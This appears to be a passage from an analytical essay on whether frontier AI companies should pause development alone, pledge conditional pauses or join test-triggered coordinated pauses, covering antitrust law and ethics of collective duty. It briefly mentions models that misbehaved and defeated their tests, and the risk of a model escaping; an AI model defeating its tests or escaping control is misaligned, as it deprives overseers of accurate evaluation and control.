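A developer might have good reason not to stop indefinitely and still have a duty to stop for two months, or to promise to stop when its rivals do. It gives up less by taking these measures than by starting an open-ended pause, so it has less excuse for refusing them. They may also do less good, and how much good they do depends heavily on their terms.

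### A pause that ends if nobody joins

Alexander had defined SURA as having no plan for what happens if the race continues. Irving supplied such a plan in November 2026. In it, one company, which could be OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research as well. The company decides for itself what counts as stopping, and can do so by naming which of its existing teams and projects will stop. Five companies that wanted to pause together would first need a definition that fitted all of them, even though one might get from many small experiments what another gets from a single large training run.

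The company then moves the affected researchers to alignment and products, so it keeps its staff and still earns money. It offers to work with other companies and governments to strengthen its definition, so that its pause gradually becomes more compatible with what they do. If they don't pause, it resumes training.

If a company chooses its own definition of a pause, rivals may suspect that it has stopped only the work it was about to finish, as one commenter suspected of Anthropic's six-week delay. Publishing the definition before the pause begins would help, as would letting outside evaluators confirm that the work has stopped.

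Which work a company stops may matter more than how long it stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its model suggests that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the wait applied throughout the transition to full automation. These forecasts are very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, pausing only large training runs is mostly a signal, and a company that wants to gain much time has to stop smaller research too.

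A limited pause may also lose less ground now than later. Rodriguez points out that if OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could later do all AI research, thousands of copies might do several months' work in that time. OpenAI says that its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. The prospect of larger losses later counts against Alexander's plan to save the pause for the end, when each week of pausing would lose the most ground.

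### A promise to stop if others do

In March 2026, protesters asked each AI company to promise to pause if the others did. Some company leaders have come close to promising this. Shapira's *Special Report* quotes a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He replied, "I think so," but added that the coordination would be hard. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals verifiably did the same.

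Neither statement is a firm pledge. Hassabis said what he would advocate, and his condition, which includes every country, may never be met. Anthropic forecast its own behaviour but didn't name the rivals that would have to stop.

Irving objects that such pledges aren't simply easier to obtain than a pause, because managers would have to halt their most valuable work based on an inference about their rivals. Anthropic has described how hard that inference would be. In the post covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), it wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

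Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has stopped. The rival then says it has stopped, moves some staff and releases nothing for months. If the company would see these signs 90 per cent of the time when a rival had stopped, and 10 per cent of the time when it hadn't, the chance that the rival has stopped rises only to 50 per cent. If evaluators inside the rival cut the rate of false signs to 1 per cent, the chance is 91 per cent. Even then, with four rivals and independent evidence about each, the chance that all four have stopped is about 68 per cent.

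OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an older pledge of this kind, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Managers could keep disputing whether a rival shares their values and whether its chances have passed one half, and OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic.

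If each of five companies sincerely promises to pause once the other four have paused, all five will keep training. A better pledge would take effect once all five had signed it. Several American states have signed a similar compact to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, which takes effect only once states with a majority of the electors have joined. Each state keeps its old system until then, so none loses anything by signing early. Developers could likewise agree to stop training on the same day, a month after the last of them had signed.

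### How the two measures can go wrong

The invented figures in the earlier comparison put the limited pause slightly ahead of the conditional pledge. The two also fail in different ways.

| | Limited pause | Conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if rivals ignore it | Some weeks or months of capability work | Almost nothing |
| Credibility as a signal | Moderate, because the company gives something up, though perhaps at a convenient moment | Low, unless the company names its conditions and would pay for breaking its word |
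| Risk of a false belief that others have stopped | Arises only when the company decides whether to extend the pause | Arises at the start, and could lead the company to pause alone by mistake |
| Risk of never resuming | Low, if there is a fixed end date | Depends on whether the pledge says what ends the pause |
| Risk of resuming too soon | High, because the date may come before rivals or researchers are ready | High, if one rival's cheating releases everyone |

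A fixed end date protects the company, but rivals who know it will be back in eight weeks have less reason to give anything up in the meantime. The company could offer to extend the pause a month at a time for as long as a rival joins it. If none does, the part of the pause meant to attract others should end. But if the company also stopped because of a fault in its own models, it shouldn't restart that work until it has fixed the fault, whatever its rivals have done.

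People disagree about how likely a long stop is to become permanent. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that if people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. But wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, thinks a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money for the field, because progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive.

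Both discuss AI development as a whole. If one company stops for two months, the others keep building and the world doesn't lose the technology. The company might lose its investors, but that is much less likely if it states an end date and keeps selling its products.

### Clauses that loosen safeguards

A company can also reserve the right to loosen its safety measures when a rival's are weaker. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most dangerous models need. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its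 safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Rodriguez describes the clause as permission to cut corners when somebody else does, but omits these conditions.

There is a reasonable case for the clause, but only where the risk is misuse by customers. If a rival's model will give anyone instructions for a particular attack, a refusal by OpenAI's model protects almost nobody and may inconvenience legitimate researchers. This is the futility argument again, and it doesn't extend to escape or theft, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape or be stolen.

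Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 60 per cent. If OpenAI only had to stay ahead of that rival, it could drop to 61 per cent. If a third company then released a model that blocked 40 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 41. The least careful company would therefore set the minimum for everyone with such a clause, unless the other conditions prevented it.

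Under a conditional pledge, by contrast, each company does more when the others do. Anyone can see that a rival has released a model and test how well its safeguards work, but it is hard to tell whether a rival has stopped training. A company with both a conditional pledge and a clause that lets it loosen its commitments would therefore find grounds to loosen much more often than grounds to pause. To be even-handed, it should require equally strong evidence for both.

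### Pausing when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in 2023 in which the trigger is a test result. It has five steps.

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
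3. Other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Everyone resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the first, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause. In the third, each signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells every developer when one fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to run the tests and pause.

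The scheme avoids part of Irving's difficulty. A developer that hears of a failure has evidence about its own models, which may share the dangerous ability, so it doesn't have to guess its rivals' intentions. But someone still has to decide what counts as failing and which models are similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave both thresholds open. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts thought that a company should pause if it detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but people who agree on that may still disagree about what is sufficient. Anthropic later found that its models passed its quick biology tests, but the results didn't establish whether the risk was high.

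OpenAI classed Astra's hacking abilities as critical in September 2026. Under a strict version of the scheme, that result might have stopped work on similar models throughout the industry. Such a scheme would also have given OpenAI a reason not to report the result, which is a good argument for having an independent auditor run the tests.

### The antitrust obstacle

Alaga and Schuett called their scheme promising but warned that it might violate antitrust law. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined the problem under American law in June 2026. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement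 to limit output, since rival companies would be agreeing to hold back new products.

The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses under public pressure runs little risk, because it hasn't agreed to anything with anyone. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. If Congress required the pause, the risk would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement.

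Safety might not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. The Court has left some room for exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it declined to condemn limits on televised college football outright, because teams can't stage a league without some agreement, but it struck the limits down after weighing their benefits and harms. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple damages.

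None of this prevents one company from pausing and another from following. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), showing that competitors behaved alike isn't enough to show that they agreed to. A pause that one company starts and rivals match is therefore legally safer than one they negotiate, but a company that invites rivals to follow must word the invitation carefully. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies for inviting a rival to collude even when the rival never accepted. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts that had used a conference call with stock analysts to tell its only competitor how they could end a price war. A public appeal about safety is very different, but "we will resume unless you stop too" sounds more like an offer than a statement that the company has paused and why.

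In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander argues that employees could agree to slow research when executives can't, because deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies. For instance, researchers at OpenAI might ask colleagues at Anthropic whether they would refuse to build a type of model that is harder to monitor, and then refuse to build it themselves. American antitrust law exempts much union activity, but in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court limited the exemption to unions that act in their own interest and don't combine with non-labour groups. If executives encouraged the deal to get around antitrust law, it might lose the exemption.

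A company that wants a joint pause can try to remove the antitrust obstacle. In his September essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies in democratic countries could agree on limits to the rate of progress, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been reconsidering their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The answer would show whether the fear of prosecution was justified, though a favourable one wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments.

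### What a company can copy from a plan for a country

Lifland and his colleagues recommend that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race. Even then, it should go as slowly as it can without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. Amodei thinks that pausing is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will probably take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow, so some deal with China is likely to be necessary.

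A single company can follow these steps in the same order. It can stop first, negotiate while its own work is paused, and resume at a slower pace if nobody joins. Irving's proposal is roughly the same, but it does not specify how fast work would resume.

A company has much less to bargain with than the United States, which can restrict chip exports to slow its rival in a way no company can do to another. Going "as slowly as possible without losing" also allows little delay when a company is level with its nearest competitor, since even a three-week lead allows only three weeks. The company can still adopt some restrictions that require little sacrifice and keep them after it resumes. One is to wait before using a new model for AI research. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Lifland's group estimates that applying this wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full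 automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a start, and Lifland thinks it is good practice for a longer one.

A company can also share what it knows. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI. One case in the model, Trust, resembles the assurance game. In another, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, Subversion ends when the follower comes to think a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, not when its supply of chips falls. This suggests that a company should spend part of its pause showing rivals what frightened it, including how its models misbehaved and which tests they defeated.

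### Duties to organise and to signal

"Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties" (2013), by the philosopher Stephanie Collins, offers one possible reason why these things could be required. Collins starts from the idea that only something able to make decisions can have a duty to act. A crowd of strangers can't make decisions as a group, so it has no duty, even if its members could save somebody by acting together. The individual members can't have a duty to do what only the group could do either. Collins argues that each may instead have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can make decisions, and that this group would then have the duty to act.

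In the example of the two passers-by and the man trapped under the beam, neither should try to lift it alone. On Collins's view, each should call out to the other, agree on where to stand and count to three. Walking past without saying anything would be wrong, even though neither had a duty to lift.

Frontier developers are somewhere between a crowd and an organised group. Several belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it can't order its members to stop. So a developer could have a duty to help create a body with that power, or to ask a government to use the power it already has. Woodard thinks a developer also has some reason to do its part in a joint pause even if that pause will never happen. Collins's account doesn't depend on that controversial claim, because a developer can do the organising by itself.

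Holly Lawford-Smith's "Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal" (2015) deals with shoppers who buy goods made in harmful ways, such as clothes from sweatshops. One shopper's refusal to buy is unlikely to change anything, and shoppers can't easily act together when none of them knows who else is willing. Lawford-Smith argues that they have an obligation to signal their willingness to one another. Ethical shopping can be such a signal, in which case its value doesn't depend on the few dollars it costs the manufacturer. Similarly, a short pause could be worthwhile as a signal to other developers, even if it delayed dangerous AI by only two or three days.

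The July 2026 petition by more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies was a signal of this kind. Their letter, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research. Employees who signed by name showed colleagues at rival companies that they were willing. The endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic reveal much less about what either company would do, because the letter asks only for preparations and commits no company to slowing down.

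The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal separates two types of people best if it is harder for one type to send than for the other. By that standard, an offer of inspections may be a better signal of sincerity than a short pause. A two-week halt sets back sincere and insincere developers about equally. A sincere developer would lose some secrecy by admitting inspectors to its data centres, but inspections would ruin the plans of a developer that meant to cheat.

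### When is trying enough?

If the second passer-by refuses to help lift the beam, the first has done what she could and needn't lift alone, though she may still have to ask the next person who comes along. But if she is sitting on the beam, she has to get off whether or not anyone helps her lift it, because her weight is crushing the man under it.

If a developer's pause would help only as part of a joint one, the developer has done enough once it has seriously tried to bring a joint pause about. Trying is not enough if its next model would add a grave danger of its own, because campaigning for a treaty doesn't make that model any safer. A developer also can't rely on one refusal for ever, because a rival that refused in March 2026 might have answered differently after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

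A company that uses its rivals as an excuse may say much the same things as a sincere one, but their conditions for pausing make them easier to tell apart. A sincere company names the rivals that must stop and the evidence it would accept, and it chooses conditions that somebody could realistically meet. It doesn't add China to the list when the American companies are about to agree. If it says antitrust law prevents an agreement, it drafts one and asks the Justice Department whether it would be legal. When a rival pauses for its own reasons, as OpenAI did in September, the company asks what the rival would need to stay paused longer.

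A company's political activity is also revealing. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation. The money doesn't prove that either company would join or refuse a pause, since a company can support rules that suit it. But a developer that paid to defeat binding limits could hardly claim that the lack of them left it no choice.

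According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic also said in June that it would meet policymakers and other AI companies over the following months to discuss coordination, and would share the outcome. Outsiders can therefore check whether it asked OpenAI and Google to pause together, on what terms, and how they answered.
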